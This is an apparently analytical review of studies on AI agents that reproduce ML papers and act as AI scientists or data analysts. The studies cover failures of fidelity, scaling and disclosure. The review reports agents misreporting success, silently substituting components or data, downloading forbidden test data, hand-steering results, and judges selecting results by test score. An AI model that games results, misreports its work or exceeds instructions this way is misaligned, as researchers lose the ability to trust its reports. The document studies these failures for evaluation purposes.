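The only compute budget that Yu and colleagues print in full allows 18 hours on a laptop GPU. If a paper compares four methods on three datasets, with five seeds per combination, and each training run takes ten hours, the full experiment needs 600 hours. Using a single seed reduces that to 120 hours, and an agent could still choose among several ways to fit the rest into 18.

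| What the agent keeps | Hours per training run | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| four methods, three datasets | 1.5 | 85% of the training time |
| four methods, one dataset | 4.5 | two datasets and 55% of the training time |
| two methods, one dataset | 9 | two methods, two datasets and 10% of the training time |

All three options are defensible, and they may lead to different conclusions. If the specification gives full-scale settings and doesn't mention scaling down, each option departs from it. If it asks for a reduced-scale version without stating what to reduce, the agent is making a choice the specification left open. Either way, a reader can't interpret the result without knowing which option the agent took.

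Running out of memory forces a similar choice. An agent might shrink the images from 256 to 64 pixels a side, which changes the data. ABE-Ralph, the system that Yu and colleagues built, is meant to allow only fixes such as processing each batch in smaller pieces and combining the gradients, the quantities that determine how the weights change. For most training objectives, the gradient of a batch of B examples is a plain average,

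g = (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_B) / B,

so splitting the batch makes no difference. But SimCLR, one of the 30 methods, learns by telling each image apart from the others in its batch. Smaller pieces give it fewer images to compare, and the supposedly harmless fix changes the method.

### Five kinds of failure

The 30 papers come from 12 areas of machine learning. Yu and colleagues sort the failures into five classes, and a run can belong to several.

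| Class | Runs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Method integrity collapse (a core part is missing or replaced) | 5 | string lookup instead of a text generator |
| Silent protocol degradation (the set-up changes without authorisation) | 6 | training from scratch instead of from a pretrained checkpoint |
| Scale-driven conclusion inversion | 4 | a small run reverses the paper's ranking |
| Quantitative key mismatch | 2 | "acc" in the results file instead of "accuracy" |
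| Incomplete execution | 16 | a third of the planned conditions |

The string lookup occurred in a reproduction of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model finds relevant documents and then writes an answer. According to the main text, the generator failed to compile, and the agent replaced it with a rule that looked for exact matches, which gave plausible scores without any training. The appendix describes a different failure, in which the generator answered from memory when retrieval failed and got 1.8% of answers exactly right, compared with 42.1% when retrieval worked. In both accounts, the overall score doesn't measure how well RAG works.

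PEGASUS is a summarisation model whose advantage comes from its pretraining. After a download error, the agent skipped the pretrained weights and trained the model from scratch on 50,000 examples. The resulting model scored 32% below BERT and 55% below BART, both of which PEGASUS beat in the original paper. This change of protocol reversed the result, so the run counts in both classes.

Scale can also reverse a ranking even when all the code is correct. Suppose that after training on n images, a vision transformer has an error rate of 8 + 6,000/√n percent and an older convolutional network has one of 12 + 2,000/√n percent. With 50,000 images, the transformer's error rate is 34.8% and the older network's is 20.9%. With 100 million, they are 8.6% and 12.2%. The two networks have equal error rates at one million images, and the transformer is better above that. An agent that reports the older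 network as better on 50,000 images is correct, but it can't conclude that a paper based on 100 million was wrong. In the audited run, the agent trained the vision transformer on a small dataset without pretraining, and convolutional networks beat it.

SimCLR counts as a reversal, but the label fits less well here because the agent never ran the baselines and so had no ranking to reverse. The paper's claim is that SimCLR beats earlier methods, while the agent reported only that performance was "above chance".

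Of the 30 runs, 13 were clean and the other 17 received 33 labels in total. All but one of the 17 were incomplete. Five had nothing worse than missing results or a misnamed file or metric, and the other 12 fell into the three more serious classes. Because 28 of the 30 runs (93%) executed robustly, at least 15 of the runs that failed the audit would have passed a check that only tested whether the code runs.

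The clearest reporting failure involves PPO, a reinforcement-learning method. All nine runs on continuous-control tasks, such as making a simulated robot walk, crashed, but the agent's report claimed success on continuous control based on a simple balancing task with discrete actions. Other cases labeled "silent" are less certain, because a program assigned the labels by searching for phrases such as "from scratch" and "random init". An agent that openly reported training from scratch could therefore get the same label as one that hid it.

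### Contracts and checks

Before a run, ABE-Ralph writes the constraints into a contract that both people and programs can read. The contract covers the required code components, the data and training settings, and the metrics, baselines and claims to test. Yu and colleagues show the contract for dense passage retrieval (DPR), a method for finding documents that answer a question. It names two datasets and a keyword-search baseline, gives an expected recall of 0.78 with an acceptable range of 0.73 to 0.80, and requires DPR to beat the baseline.

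GPT-4.1 generated this contract, which permits smaller batches and fewer epochs (passes through the data) but sets no minimum for either. Yu and colleagues treat an unreported cut in batch size or epochs as silent protocol degradation. Under this contract, an agent that made such a cut would be filling a gap in the contract, and its only fault would be failing to report the cut.

The contract also reveals the expected result, which Kohler and colleagues took care to hide from their agents. After the main run, the agent can revise its code and try again, stopping once it judges that the results support the paper's hypotheses. This rule favours confirmation because the agent keeps working only when it finds the results unsupportive.

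Three checks follow the run. Yu and colleagues define the numerical one as

sign(m − b) = sign(m\* − b\*) and |m − m\*| / |m\*| ≤ ε,

where m and b are the new scores of the method and the baseline, m\* and b\* are the original scores, and ε is the tolerance. The method must keep its advantage and come close to its published score. The logic check compares the code, logs and results with the paper's claims. The code check compares the program's structure with that of the reference algorithm.

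The appendix contains pseudocode for all three checks, which is much simpler than the paper's description. The numerical check only confirms that the results file has an entry for each dataset and for the method. For the logic check, Claude compares the agent's report with the paper's main claims and gives a verdict, so it could easily miss a change that the agent left out of its report. The code check searches the main program for a list of required components, but the printed DPR contract has no such list. If the pseudocode matches the real code, the checks that ran differ from the ones the paper describes.

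Yu and colleagues also removed each check in turn. The average score was 44.2 with all the checks in place, and it fell by 5.5 points without the logic check, 1.6 without the code check and 0.7 without the numerical check. They conclude that numbers alone are a poor safeguard, and the string-lookup case supports this. The ablation is weaker evidence because it deleted parts of the agent's prompts. Removing the "logic check" removed instructions to audit the results and look for root causes, so the 5.5-point drop may come mostly from no longer telling the agent to review and repair its work. The small effect of the numerical check is also unsurprising, because in the pseudocode it changes the final verdict only when the results file is missing.

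### Whose failures the counts describe

All these counts come from ABE-Ralph's own runs, although Yu and colleagues discuss them as failures of current agents in general. ABE-Ralph's agents had a contract, a prescribed workflow and three checks, and 17 of 30 runs still failed. The audit found problems but had not prevented them. The study gives no matching counts for the four comparison systems, so it can't show how often an agent without the checks fails in these ways. For Claude Code, Yu and colleagues report only that it often bypassed parts of a network or lowered image resolution to keep the program running.

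Every system received the same constraints, the other four through their prompts. Many of the failures are therefore departures from explicit instructions, such as never running a baseline named in the contract or leaving out a required dataset, rather than choices about unspecified details. The small-scale reversals are harder to classify, because an agent could follow a reduced-scale contract exactly and still get the opposite result.

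ABE-Ralph came first in the overall comparison with 58.8 points out of 100, ahead of Claude Code with 51.0. The overall score is

0.20 × design + 0.25 × reliability + 0.25 × rigour + 0.30 × completeness.

It leaves out alignment with the original method, where ABE-Ralph led by 90 to 78, and a separate language-model review, where every system scored below 15. The ranking therefore doesn't depend directly on that review. The division into clean and failed runs depends much more on a model's judgement, because Claude both carried out ABE-Ralph's workflow and judged the resulting reports.

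### Unspent compute

Yu and colleagues attribute most of the incomplete runs to hardware limits. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to doubt that such limits are the usual explanation. Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues asked four models to reproduce one central result from each of 100 papers presented at NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference. For each paper, they chose the experiment that needed the least compute while still supporting the main claim, and set the compute budget to fit that experiment.

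Only 73 of the 400 runs succeeded, and the failed runs used an average of 29% of their budget. On the 12 most demanding papers, the agents used 6.2% of the available compute and succeeded in one of 48 runs. The most common error, made in 63 runs, was to write the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers.

If an agent shrinks an experiment and leaves compute unspent, the hardware didn't force the cut. The limit may still have influenced it, since the agent may have expected to run out. Both studies may be right about their own settings, because a budget tailored to each paper is more generous than a laptop. Cost kept Salunkhe and colleagues from testing any Claude, GPT or Gemini model.

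The agents' own verdicts were unreliable in both directions. MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43 successes and had 10, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash claimed 19 and had 27. The counts of actual successes depend on an audit by Claude Sonnet 5, whose verdicts agreed fairly well with human graders' (an F1 score of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement).

Even with plentiful compute, an agent still has to choose how much of a paper to reproduce. In *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (2026), an agent with access to a university cluster reproduced four papers three times each and matched every target. But the number of targets differed between runs that had the same paper and prompts. For one paper, the three runs had 8, 8 and 25 targets. Matching every target is a stronger result in the run with 25, and someone who sees only one run can't tell how much it left out. More compute also doesn't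 give an agent a good research plan. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, agents with six days and thousands of dollars of compute completed all the engineering but made no substantial progress on the research questions.

### Permission to scale down

Scaling down can also be part of the task. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) describes *Replica*, a set of 310 tasks. In each one, an agent receives a paper with one results figure removed and has 60 minutes and a seventh of a graphics processor to recreate the figure. If the full experiment won't fit within these limits, the instructions tell the agent to "do the most faithful scaled-down version you can" and to explain in the write-up what changed and why. They suggest a smaller model, fewer steps or fewer seeds, and warn of a penalty for scaling down unnecessarily.

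These instructions let the agent depart from the original experiment, which it was likely to do anyway, but require it to disclose the change. The agent must still decide what counts as a faithful smaller version, and Falck and colleagues leave this open on purpose to train that kind of judgement.

A language model writes a separate rubric for each task. Another model, GPT-5.5, scores the attempt from 0 to 1 on five dimensions: visual match, support for the paper's claim, fidelity of the implementation, use of the available time and compute, and scientific integrity. GPT-5.5 can inspect the code, its history and the full record of the run, and rerun the code if necessary.

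One printed rubric concerns a 2002 paper on LSTMs, a type of neural network with memory. The paper compares a standard LSTM with one that has extra "peephole" connections to three internal gates. The agent can get full marks for fidelity with fewer seeds and settings than the original, as long as it keeps the comparison that the figure is meant to show. It gets about half marks if it omits the connections to one gate, and none if it trains only one of the two networks.

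The overall score is the plain average of the five dimensions, so fidelity counts for only a fifth of it. An attempt with 0.5 for fidelity and full marks for everything else would score 0.9.

Falck and colleagues used these scores to train *Faraday*, a model with 27 billion parameters that plans the research and delegates the coding to GPT-5.5. On 68 held-out tasks from scientific applications of AI, it scored an average of 6% higher than Claude Opus 4.8 and 8% higher than GPT-5.5 working alone. On the training tasks, Faraday scored higher than Claude on experimental depth, support for the claim and visual match, but about the same on fidelity and integrity. So training produced more thorough replications than Claude's, but not clearly more faithful or honest ones.

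The individual cases look more impressive. In another experiment from the LSTM paper, the networks at first failed to learn. When Faraday's coding agent began to set the weights by hand, Faraday stopped it and found a training procedure that worked. GPT-5.5, working alone, steered the network towards the desired behaviour through its starting weights and extra training objectives, then picked a checkpoint that showed the expected result. In a chemistry task, GPT-5.5 built a model that could not generate molecules and took every molecule in its figure from the dataset, much like the string lookup in the RAG run. Falck and colleagues chose these cases from those with the largest gaps in Faraday's favour, so they illustrate what can happen but not how often.

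Claude Opus 4.8 rewrote GPT-5.5's prompt 24 times using the judge's feedback, but GPT-5.5 did not do meaningfully better with the final version. In that version, Claude described disclosure as "largely solved" but prohibited a long list of shortcuts, including hand-tuned substitutes and favourable stopping points. It also criticised agents for submitting their work with more than 40 minutes left.

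All these comparisons use the kind of judge that Faraday was trained to score well with. Falck and colleagues tested the judge against human experts on ten tasks, chosen because two versions of the judge disagreed about them. Agreement, measured by Kendall's τ (the share of pairs ranked in the same order minus the share ranked in the opposite order), was 0.19 between the judge and a human and 0.30 between two humans. Ignoring ties, the judge and a human ordered about 60% of pairs the same way, and two humans about 65%. In a separate study, experts preferred Faraday to both rivals in 29 of 41 comparisons, but these covered only attempts where the judge already put Faraday well ahead.

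### Considering a compliant option and rejecting it

Agents sometimes recognise what a specification requires and still depart from it. In *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents*, Wang and Zhang (2026) study cases in which an agent considers an option that meets a requirement but, for a reason it finds acceptable, commits to one that doesn't. They call this specification satisficing, after Herbert Simon's term for settling on an option that is good enough.

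Their main example comes from software engineering. An agent had to write a function that repairs failed fields in a record with new data "while preserving structured fields", meaning those already converted correctly. It first considered applying the new data only to the failed fields, which would have met the requirement. But this would have erased some error messages it was trying to keep, so it decided to merge all the old and new data, which could overwrite correct fields. In its reasoning, the agent called this "arguably not 'preserving', but likely acceptable", and reinterpreted the requirement to allow it. The code failed two of 69 tests.

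The agent reinterpreted the requirement, which made a departure from it look like a choice about something left unspecified. Wang and Zhang find three other kinds of reason for departures. An agent may decide that some of the cases covered by a requirement will never arise, that a weaker version is good enough, or that the requirement conflicts with another. In the SimCLR run, the agent seems to have accepted a weaker version. It had queued the baselines, so it had evidently planned the comparison, but it settled for beating chance. Yu and colleagues don't report the agent's reasoning, so its motive is unknown.

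Asking such an agent to look for mistakes is unlikely to help, because it doesn't consider its choice a mistake. Wang and Zhang instead interrupt it just before it writes code, posing as the people who wrote the task. They ask where the agent has concluded that a requirement could be handled differently, supposedly to help them revise the task description. In a later message, they reveal that the first was not from the task's writers and tell the agent to check each choice it reported against the original task.

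The agent reported 90 such choices in 61 of 113 tasks with GPT-5.6-Luna, and 227 in 105 tasks with DeepSeek V4 Flash. Two other models classified these reports, and a human checked only the cases where they disagreed. The counts include cases where the agent was still undecided, so they don't measure how often it would have broken a requirement.

The procedure raised GPT-5.6-Luna's success rate from 44.3% to 50.2%, averaged over four runs. In single runs by Wang and Zhang, the agent solved 56 tasks with the full procedure, 50 with an ordinary request to check for mistakes, 49 with the same question but no advisory role, and 49 with no intervention. Success rates varied by about three percentage points between runs, so the benefit of the role is plausible but not certain.

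These were programming tasks with tests that could show whether the code complied. The method's question is also asked only once, before the agent writes any code. Under a compute limit, the reason to accept a weaker reproduction may not appear until later, as when the PEGASUS checkpoint failed to download.

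## Benchmarks, metrics and baselines chosen by AI scientist systems

An AI scientist system, which carries a research topic from first idea to finished paper, has to choose its own datasets, metrics and baselines, whereas a reproduction takes them from the original paper. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tested how two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, make these choices. It looked for four faults: picking favourable benchmarks, letting test data leak into training, reporting only the more favourable metric, and deciding which result to report after seeing the test scores.

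Both systems and their models are old by now. The AI Scientist v2, for example, used o3-mini to write code because the default, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was no longer available. In *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026), several systems built a classifier for variable stars. The AI Scientist v2 reached a balanced accuracy of 63.4%, compared with 80.9% for an ordinary coding agent given a single prompt. Luo and colleagues' percentages are therefore weak evidence about current agents. Their experimental designs remain more useful, because each isolates a single choice.

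All four tests use a task that Luo and colleagues invented. The system must train a classifier to accept or reject sequences of coloured shapes according to a hidden rule, such as "exactly three triangles, and the fourth shape is red". No model could have memorised results for this task or learned which of its datasets researchers prefer.

### Choosing four of twenty datasets

For the benchmark test, Luo and colleagues built 20 datasets of increasing difficulty. The harder ones had more complex rules, more symbols or longer sequences. They gave each dataset a random five-letter name and shuffled the list for every run. The system saw only each dataset's name and a "best published score", which the researchers had made up and set higher for easier datasets. It had to choose four datasets for its experiments.

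Agent Laboratory chose datasets in 945 of 1,000 runs, and in 82.4% of those it took the first four on the list. A random choice would pick those four once in 4,845 times. In a control condition, Luo and colleagues removed every mention of the best published scores. The system still took the first four in 79.6% of 927 choices, so the scores had little effect on the choice.

By contrast, showing the scores to the AI Scientist v2 caused it to favor the easiest datasets. The system produced 1,000 research ideas in each condition. With the scores shown, 350 ideas included a choice of dataset, and 47.1% of those choices were in the easiest of five difficulty levels. Without the scores, the figure was 18.0% of 308 choices, close to the 20% expected by chance.

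The reason for the preference is less clear. High accuracy is more likely on an easy dataset, but here the score to beat was also higher. The instructions may have contributed, since the system had to justify its choice partly by how the datasets "align with your algorithm's strengths", which comes close to inviting a favourable selection. When the two systems chose among the 20, they were settling something the prompt left open. Roughly two thirds of the ideas from The AI Scientist v2 included no choice, which departed from the prompt's explicit instruction to make one.

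Luo and colleagues stopped both systems at the planning stage, so this test shows what the systems planned to run. In a pilot study, Agent Laboratory never changed its choice after that stage.

### Data the systems made for themselves

To test for leakage, Luo and colleagues flipped 20% or 30% of the labels, either in the validation and test data or in the training data as well. If 20% of the test labels are wrong, a classifier that has learned the rule perfectly will score 80%. A score well above that suggests the system saw the test labels or did not use the real test set.

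Each system completed 20 runs, and neither trained on the test data, but The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% accuracy in three runs and 97.5% in a fourth. In those four runs and a fifth, it used only part of the data or generated its own, although the prompt included code for loading the full dataset. Agent Laboratory did the same in two runs, according to its logs to speed up training or prototyping. Neither of its two papers disclosed the change, and the papers from The AI Scientist v2 sometimes didn't either. The task specified which data to use, so the undisclosed changes were silent departures from it.

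Comparing scores with the 70% accuracy ceiling would not have revealed that Agent Laboratory used synthetic data in one run and a subset in another. The synthetic-data run scored 66.0%, below the ceiling. The subset run scored 71.0%, but with 1,000 test examples the standard error would be about 1.4 points, so the one-point excess could easily be chance. Luo and colleagues had to look at what the system had run.

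Their conclusion nevertheless lists data leakage among the failures they found evidence of. In *Hidden Pitfalls of AI Scientist Agents*, a talk about the study, Kasirzadeh also said that the systems look at test data. The paper's results contain no such case.

However, newer systems have obtained test labels or data. Queen and colleagues excluded Kosmos from a protein-prediction test because it had retrieved the benchmark's labels and scores from the internet. An autonomous run of their own system, DiscoveryAgent, downloaded held-out test data despite an instruction not to. The invented shapes task could not have revealed this behaviour, because its labels weren't online.

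### Two equally valid metrics

The metric test required two measures with no good reason to prefer either. Luo and colleagues defined shape-weighted accuracy as

SWA = (sum of cᵢ over correctly classified sequences) / (sum of cᵢ over all sequences),

where cᵢ is the number of different shapes in sequence i. Colour-weighted accuracy (CWA) counts colours instead. Suppose one sequence has four different shapes and another has only one. A classifier that gets only the first right has an SWA of 4/5, or 80%, although its plain accuracy is 50%.

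The researchers then made the two metrics diverge. In one version of the test data, they flipped 30% of the labels on sequences with all four shapes, which lowers SWA more than CWA. In the other, they did the same for sequences with all four colours, which lowers CWA more than SWA. A simple baseline classifier scored 3.4 points lower on SWA than on CWA in the first version, and 5.0 points lower on CWA than on SWA in the second. A system that reports whichever metric looks better should therefore report CWA in the first version and SWA in the second.

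Luo and colleagues ran each system 40 times, ten for each combination of test data and order of the metrics in the prompt. When SWA came first, Agent Laboratory reported only SWA in all 20 runs, including the ten in which it was the less favorable metric. When CWA came first, it reported both metrics in 17 runs and only SWA in three. SWA was the more favorable metric in those three runs, but this is thin evidence of deliberate selection, and the order of the metrics had a much larger effect on which ones the system reported.

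The AI Scientist v2 reported both CWA and SWA in 22 of its 40 runs and only SWA in two. In the other 16 it reported neither, and used F1, training loss or a metric of its own. The instructions are partly responsible, because they request metrics "like" CWA and SWA, which allows others. But they later require test performance on "the provided metrics", so a paper that reports neither still departs from the specification.

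### Selection by test score

Both systems run several experiments and use a language model as a judge to decide which one to develop or report. Luo and colleagues tested this step separately. They took 20 research projects and picked five experiments from each that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test performance. They then reversed the test scores to make a second version, in which the experiment with the best training and validation results had the worst test result. Each judge chose ten times per project from each version, making 200 choices per version.

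| Experiment chosen | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, test scores reversed | The AI Scientist v2, original scores | The AI Scientist v2, test scores reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on training and validation data | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst on training and validation data | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Reversing the test scores changed the judges' choices, so the judges were not ignoring those scores. Some of the shift may be reasonable, since a person might also distrust an experiment that does well in validation and badly on the test. But The AI Scientist v2 chose the experiment with the worst training and validation results almost half the time, which is much harder to defend. Although the instructions were to tune on the validation data, the systems' developers had given the judge access to test scores, so this fault lies partly in the design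 of the software.

It is hard to predict whether current agents will select results in this way. In Gunsilius and colleagues' experiments, frontier agents refused to search for favourable results in one setting but searched for them in up to 100% of their analyses in another. In *ScientistOne*, Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026) audited 75 papers by five systems, including The AI Scientist v2, and reran the submitted code. For the worst system, they confirmed the reported score in only 42% of the papers they could check. Their own system passed every time, but they had built it to meet the audit's standard.

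### What a reviewer can see in the paper and in the logs

Luo and colleagues also tested whether a reviewer could detect the four faults. For each fault they collected 200 projects, half with it and half without. Leakage and metric misuse were rare or absent in the systems' own work, so the researchers inserted them by hand. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged each project twice, first from the paper alone and then from the paper, logs and code.

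| Fault | Accuracy, paper alone | Accuracy, with logs and code | False alarms, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark selection | 57.5% | 72.5% | 42% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% | 22% |
| Metric misuse | 49.0% | 73.5% | 29% |
| Selection after the fact | 53.5% | 70.0% | 27% |
| Overall | 51.4% | 74.0% | 30% |

Given only the paper, the model did about as well as a coin toss. With the logs and code it was clearly better, but not good enough to screen papers by itself. If one paper in ten had a particular fault, fewer than a quarter of the model's flags would be correct. If its errors on the four faults were independent, it would wrongly flag 77% of faultless papers at least once. The comparison doesn't separate the value of the logs from that of the code.

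Queen and colleagues ran a similar test with newer models. They took 50 claims from a DiscoveryAgent report, altered 25 of them to make the results look better, and asked GPT-5.6-Sol to find the altered ones. Its F1 score (maximum 1) was 0.965 when it had the full record of the research and 0.268 when it had only the report. Luo and colleagues set a harder problem, because a badly chosen benchmark doesn't contradict the record as an altered number always does.

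Logs are also less useful when the evidence is scattered. An ordinary coding agent warned in one report that it had used the same validation data to select and evaluate its model. Queen and colleagues deleted the warning, and GPT-5.6-Sol missed the deletion in all three audits, although the logs contained the evidence, spread over several experiments.

Queen and colleagues gave eight participants an hour each to find errors planted in a research paper. The four who had only the paper and code found an average of 0.25 errors each. The other four, who also had the research records and an AI assistant to search them, averaged 3.5. The sample is tiny, and the study doesn't show whether the records or the assistant made the difference.

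*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 117 papers written by newer agents, with and without access to the code and logs. An automated reviewer that saw only the manuscripts gave Claude Code's papers an average of 5.45 out of 10, about the same as human submissions to the machine-learning conference ICLR. Reviewers who could also inspect the code and logs scored them 0.85 points lower, though part of the drop may come from using different reviewers. Mismatches between the reported results and the agent's own files are more concrete evidence. They appeared in 5% of Codex's papers, 31% of Claude Code's and 77% of Kimi Code's.

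### Leaving nearly everything open

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues left almost every choice to the agent. In what they call a shadow evaluation, they gave agents the central questions of two NeurIPS submissions that were not yet public. An author of the original paper then graded each result as a conference submission. The agents used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use and a separate budget for GPUs.

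The first question was whether researchers can break a language model's persona down into traits and control them by changing the model's weights. The specification did not name the traits, the training data or how to measure the traits. For the second question, the agent had to design an alarm for when TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data, becomes less accurate on new data whose correct answers are unknown.

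| Criterion | Personas paper | TabPFN paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2, reject | 1, strong reject |

Kirgis and colleagues identify five causes of failure from the logs. The agents misjudged how much evidence a good paper needs, and drew conclusions from small, synthetic or hand-picked data. They couldn't find creative ways to repair a weak design, and they didn't start again when an approach failed. The TabPFN agent, for example, tried and rejected six approaches within 14 hours, then never revised its overall approach in the remaining 110 hours. The agents also managed their resources badly, leaving more than half of the model budget unspent. Finally, they lost track of their instructions as the run went on, which Kirgis and colleagues call instruction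 drift.

### Hand-picked traits and a rebuilt baseline

For the personas paper, the agent chose to study whether a model is formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious or technical. The grader, David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute, saw no principle behind this list and noted that the results did not hold for a larger set of ten traits. The choice of traits was therefore outcome-critical, in this report's terms.

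The agent mainly measured each trait by the share of words in a text that appeared on a list for that trait. Because it had trained the models on text typical of the trait, a model that had only picked up cheerful vocabulary would count as more cheerful. The human researchers made more defensible choices. Their finished paper, *Persona Cartography* (2026), uses the five OCEAN personality traits, which include openness and extraversion, and measures them with multiple-choice tests and a language-model judge calibrated against a human-validated panel.

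The TabPFN agent tested its alarm mostly on artificial changes it made to the data. The alarm reached an AUROC of 0.76 on these changes but only 0.60, not far above chance, on real ones. The agent compared the alarm with two existing methods only on the artificial changes. It wrote its own version of one of these methods, D3M, although the original code is public. A faulty version would make the new method look better, much as light tuning may have made the human baseline easier to beat in Anthropic's April experiment.

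The grader, Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto, also couldn't tell which alarm had produced one of the results tables, because the main text and the appendix describe different alarms. Nguyen's most serious objection was that the paper's agent concluded that no signal from inside the model could work after a few such signals had failed.

The alarm that the agent finally recommended also departed from the specification. It uses only the model's predictions, but the question called for a method that depends on special features of models like TabPFN. The paper discloses this departure.

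### Instructions the agents stopped following

The clearest cases of instruction drift involve simple rules. Both papers ran over the nine-page limit and would have been rejected without review. Each agent had one paid credit for refine.ink, the strongest reviewing tool available to it, but only one agent used its credit.

In trial runs, Kirgis and colleagues had also seen agents settle on an approach too early, so they set aside 48 hours for exploration before any writing. A second agent could end this period early if it judged the exploration sufficient. The personas agent planned to explore for about 42 hours but stopped after five, having got some positive results from the first of three methods. Kirgis and colleagues report that the agents acknowledged such rules early in the run and later ignored them. The researchers suspect that the rules were lost when the software condensed the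 agents' working history to save space.

These are departures from the specification, while the choice of traits and the word lists filled gaps in it. A stricter specification could have settled the traits in advance, but it wouldn't have helped with the page limit, which the agents already had.

### Bad choices in plain view

Kirgis and colleagues read the agents' code and raw output and found no case in which an agent hid or misrepresented results to make its paper more convincing. The agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them. Subagents, which worked on parts of the project, misreported results five times, but the main agent caught every case. Nguyen praised the TabPFN paper for documenting its limitations.

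The systems Luo and colleagues studied sometimes swapped the dataset without mentioning it. The newer agents, by contrast, disclosed most of their choices, but the choices were poor and the disclosures hard to use. Africa described the personas paper as so heavily hedged that it often obscured what the agent had done.

Disclosure didn't lead the agents to change their approach either. The personas agent's own AI reviewer called its traits hand-picked and "the friendliest possible case". This was also one of Africa's main criticisms, but the AI review listed it among many minor points, and the agent treated all the points as about equally important.

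Luo and colleagues changed one thing at a time, so they can attribute the preference for easy datasets to the published scores, whereas Kirgis and colleagues can't tell whether better traits, a better measure or more training data would have fixed the personas paper. But Luo and colleagues could test only choices they had thought of and listed. In the shadow evaluations, the agents had to come up with the alternatives themselves. They did this fairly well, since both graders found the early ideas similar to their own, but the agents then discarded those ideas after experiments too small to be conclusive.

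### Graders who had their own answer

Two papers are too few to estimate how often agents fail at such work, and both are empirical studies of the kind NeurIPS publishes. The graders knew an AI had written the papers, and they had spent months answering the same questions in their own way. In a side comment, Africa wrote that the personas paper "basically misses the point of our paper". The review also suggests OCEAN, which Africa's own team had used, as a principled source of traits. Nobody graded a human paper under the same conditions, so it is unclear how harshly these graders would have judged one.

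But several of the objections don't depend on the graders' preferences. Anyone can check the page count or see that the agent rebuilt a public baseline. The AI reviewers, which had no competing answer of their own, raised many of the same problems, though they mostly recommended a weak reject, which was milder than the graders' verdict.

The researchers had expectations too. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) say their known position in the debate on whether AI will soon improve itself could influence their research. Before the experiment, twelve of the study's co-authors gave the agents a median 30% chance of at least a weak accept. The team then spent over a hundred hours on the logs, and expectations can shape such reading, as Arcadia's researchers suspected. Kirgis and colleagues have released the reviews, and the logs and code for the question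 that is now public.

They also repeated the TabPFN task with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's coding software. This agent again ran experiments that were too small and produced nothing new. It made the opposite budgeting mistake, spending the full $3,000 in just over two days with nearly 100 hours left. But it found and used a dataset with a real change, so the task did not force the first agent to rely on artificial changes.

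## Many AI analysts given the same data and question

Kirgis and colleagues could see from two runs which choices an agent made, but not how much other reasonable choices would have changed the result. Many-analyst studies measure this directly by giving many analysts the same data and hypothesis, having them work independently, and comparing their answers. In 2018, Silberzahn and colleagues asked 29 teams whether soccer referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not. In 2022, Breznau and colleagues asked 73 teams whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, and the estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive.

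Many-analyst studies take a lot of work to run with people. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) reports that one such study in finance took 164 teams and about 27 person-years. Gao and Xiao ran a similar design with 150 AI agents in about 25 hours for $1,558. With agents, researchers can also change one thing about the analyst, such as a stated belief, and keep everything else fixed.

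### Three datasets and five personas

In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) collected 4,946 analyses from two Claude and two Qwen models. They told each agent which quantity to estimate, so agents could not disagree because they had measured different things. The agents chose how to clean the data, which variables to control for, which model to fit and how to calculate standard errors. Each agent then declared the hypothesis supported or not supported.

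| Data | Hypothesis | Choices that differed between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Soccer records | referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players | linear or logistic model; clustering of standard errors; treatment of rare events |
| A trial of AI coding tools | AI assistance makes programming tasks take longer | model structure; handling of zeros; control variables |
| US election surveys | people who watch more TV news hold policy views closer to their stated ideology | number of control variables; regression method; standard errors; pooling of election years |

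Each agent also had one of five personas. One was neutral, one expected the hypothesis to be false, and one expected it to be true. The other two were told to search exhaustively for the strongest defensible evidence supporting the hypothesis, and the more extreme one was also told to succeed by any means and not mention the exercise in its report.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 audited the full transcript of every run and rejected those with invented results, the wrong quantity or no measure of uncertainty. It passed 67% of runs. It rejected 21% to 23% of runs for each of the first three personas, but 53% and 57% for the two that sought confirmation. It rejected its own model's analyses least often, at 18%, which may be because they were better or because auditor and analyst shared an idea of what is acceptable.

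The approved runs still disagreed, and on the election surveys their estimates fell on both sides of zero. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis differed between the most sceptical and most confirmation-seeking personas by 34 percentage points on the election surveys and 66 on the programming trial. Screening narrowed this gap but did not close it. Merely expecting a particular answer had a modest effect.

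*ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) estimated how much each choice affected the verdicts in 204 of the soccer runs. Together, the choices explained 49% of the variation in verdicts, or 29% when the statistical model was tested on runs that were not used to fit it. The method for calculating standard errors contributed 11 of the 49 points, and no other choice contributed more than about 4. Standard errors affect how certain an estimate looks without changing the estimate, so two agents can get the same estimate and reach opposite verdicts. Personas may account for some of this influence, because confirmation-seeking agents were instructed to prefer standard errors that favoured the hypothesis.

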